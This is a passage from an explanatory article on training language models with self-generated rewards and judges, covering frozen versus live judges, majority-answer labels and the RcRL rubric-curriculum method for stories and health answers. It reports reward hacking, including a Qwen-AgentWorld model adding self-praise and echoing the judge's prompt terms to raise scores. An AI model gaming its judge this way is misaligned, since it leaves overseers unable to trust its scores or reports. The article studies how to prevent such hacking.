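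Researchers usually track diversity with entropy, which Sun and colleagues call the uncertainty of single answers. Entropy falls as the model concentrates on fewer texts. In their theory this fall is a gain in capability, but elsewhere it counts as a loss of diversity. Concentrating on the one right answer to a sum is desirable, but concentrating on a few short stories is a loss in itself, since a user who asks for ten stories doesn't want ten versions of one.

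The training signal also disappears when a model's answers stop varying. Most of these methods score an answer by how far its reward exceeds the average for its prompt, so if all the answers earn the same reward, the model doesn't change. This can protect a model's accuracy. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer to each. Training then had almost no effect, and accuracy stayed high. On a large set, the model kept meeting new problems to which it gave differing answers, and giving the same answer to all of them was an easy way to raise the reward.

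### Frozen and live judges

With a live judge, the reward can rise because the answers improve, because they become more persuasive, or because training has changed the judge. Freezing the judge rules out the third cause, but a frozen judge can't learn to recognise new kinds of mistakes, and its weaknesses stay the same throughout training. Moonshot kept training K2 as a judge for this reason.

A live judge can do harm here if its scores rise more for some answers than for others, for example those that include a claim that they are correct. As with training on pairs, there is no harm if the scores rise equally for every answer.

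Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between using a live and a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B-Base as the judge in runs of ordinary length. With two of their other frozen judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then fell, so freezing the judge isn't enough to prevent reward hacking.

Shafayat and colleagues had more success with frozen labels. They recorded the original model's majority answer to every problem before training and rewarded agreement with those answers throughout. Training was much more stable than with labels from the current model and reached about the same accuracy. A stored answer is harder to exploit than a frozen judge, because the content of a new solution can sway the judge's verdict but can't change the stored answer.

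*Co-rewarding* describes another way to make agreement harder to exploit. The model answers both the original question and a rephrased version, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. Swapping labels usually worked better than training on either version alone or on both without the swap, so the benefit didn't come only from having more questions.

Training on easier problems also helps. Shafayat and colleagues kept only the one-third of DAPO problems on which the original model's answers agreed most often, a selection that requires no known answers. The model improved through three passes over this data without reward hacking, and it reached about the same accuracy as training with known answers on the full set. On easier problems, the majority answer is right more often, and solving the problem is a more practical way to earn the reward than reward hacking.

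A user with even a few known answers can stop training when accuracy on them begins to fall. On DAPO, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, and 1% of the problems was enough to find the peak. Stopping there keeps the best version of the model but doesn't allow it to improve further.

Sun and colleagues found that it made little difference whether a limited amount of outside help came early or late in training. But their theory leaves out reward hacking, and a known answer may be less useful after a collapse than before it.

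Developers of larger systems also mix in checks that a judge's preferences can't affect. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen team (2026) trained models to predict how a computer would respond to a command, with a language model scoring the predictions. The predictions began to include self-praise, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judging prompt. The team then added a program that checked some predictions exactly, weighting its results and the judge's scores one to nine. They also hid the model's reasoning from the judge and told the judge to require an exact match wherever the right output was predictable. They don't describe the judge as a copy of the model in training, but training would encourage self-praise just as much if a model judged itself.

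### More than a thousand steps of storytelling

Most of these remedies don't work for short stories. Motwani and colleagues developed a method for such open-ended tasks, called Rubric Curriculum RL (RcRL), and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

The first experiment tested whether a model can pick out the better of its own stories. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both already trained as assistants, each wrote N stories per prompt, compared every pair, and chose the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then judged the chosen stories against single drafts. The chosen stories won more than half the time even when N was two, and their win rate rose with N. Qwen3-8B had the higher win rate at every N.

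In training, Qwen3-4B writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares them in pairs. A story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The judge applies each criterion separately, and training adds a new one every 100 steps. The first of the 13 criteria is whether the story follows the prompt, and the last is originality. The newest criterion gets half of the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With five criteria, the fifth counts for 1/2 and each of the others for 1/8.

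The 100-step interval comes from a test in which models trained on a single criterion for 200 steps. Their stories kept improving on that criterion, but overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. Adding a new criterion at that point changes what the judge rewards before the model exploits the first criterion too much.

With a fixed list of criteria and absolute scores, the win rate against the original model levelled off early, at between 55% and 65%. With RcRL, it kept rising and reached about 75% by step 1,300. These figures come from FictionBench, a test of story writing with GPT-5.2 as judge. The table separates the effects of pairwise verdicts and staged criteria, and adds results from a second writing test with the same judge:

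| Criteria | Verdicts | FictionBench | Creative Writing Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Scores | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| In stages | Scores | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| All at once | Pairwise | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| In stages | Pairwise | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the pairwise verdicts. Adding the criteria in stages contributes about four points on one test and one point on the other, and only when the verdicts are pairwise. Motwani and colleagues also tried three random orders of the criteria. Win rates ranged from 74% to 81% on FictionBench and from 51% to 72% on the other test, so the order could matter more than the staging.

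The effect on diversity is clearer. RcRL kept 93% of the original model's entropy, compared with 73% for the fixed list with scores. Its stories repeated phrases less than the original model's did. Stories from the fixed list repeated them more and sometimes contained stray symbols or foreign words. Adding the usual KL penalty to RcRL reduced the FictionBench win rate to 50.5%, no better than without training.

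Human readers also preferred the trained model's stories. Three professionals with creative writing experience each compared 500 pairs of stories without knowing which model had written them, and chose the RcRL story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. The readers showed no significant preference for longer stories, which addresses the main doubt about Llama 2's gains from self-rewarding.

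Results varied more with other models as judges. On Creative Writing Bench, RcRL won 65% of comparisons judged by DeepSeek V3.2 and 59% of those judged by Claude 4.5 Opus. But when Claude scored the stories one at a time, the average score fell from 40.8 to 40.0 out of 100.

Larger Qwen3 models gained more from the same training, with win rates against their original versions rising from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. Training also brought the 4-billion-parameter model closer to larger ones. Its win rate rose from 12.1% to 40.0% against Qwen3-8B and from 1.8% to 27.9% against Qwen3-14B.

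Motwani and colleagues then applied the method to HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. The table shows the improvement over the original Qwen3-4B on the full test and on a part of it for which several medical professionals had confirmed the grading criteria:

| Training | Full test | Confirmed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, scores | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Separate criteria for each question | +13.5% | +10.5% |
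| Staged criteria, scores | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Staged criteria, pairwise verdicts | +14.6% | +25.4% |

For health questions, the staging matters most and pairwise verdicts add little, which is the reverse of the result for stories. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to check than criteria for stories. Whether an answer lists the side effects of a treatment is close to a yes-or-no question, so a model can score the answer reliably without comparing it with another.

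The original model made every judgment during training, but people wrote the 13 criteria for stories and chose their order. The 13 health criteria drew partly on HealthBench's grading criteria, so the training contained information about how the test is scored. All the reported results come from outside evaluations by people, by stronger models or against HealthBench's criteria. The experiments show that a model can keep improving for more than a thousand steps when it judges its own work against criteria it is given. They don't test whether it could choose the criteria itself, and Motwani and colleagues leave finding criteria automatically to future work.
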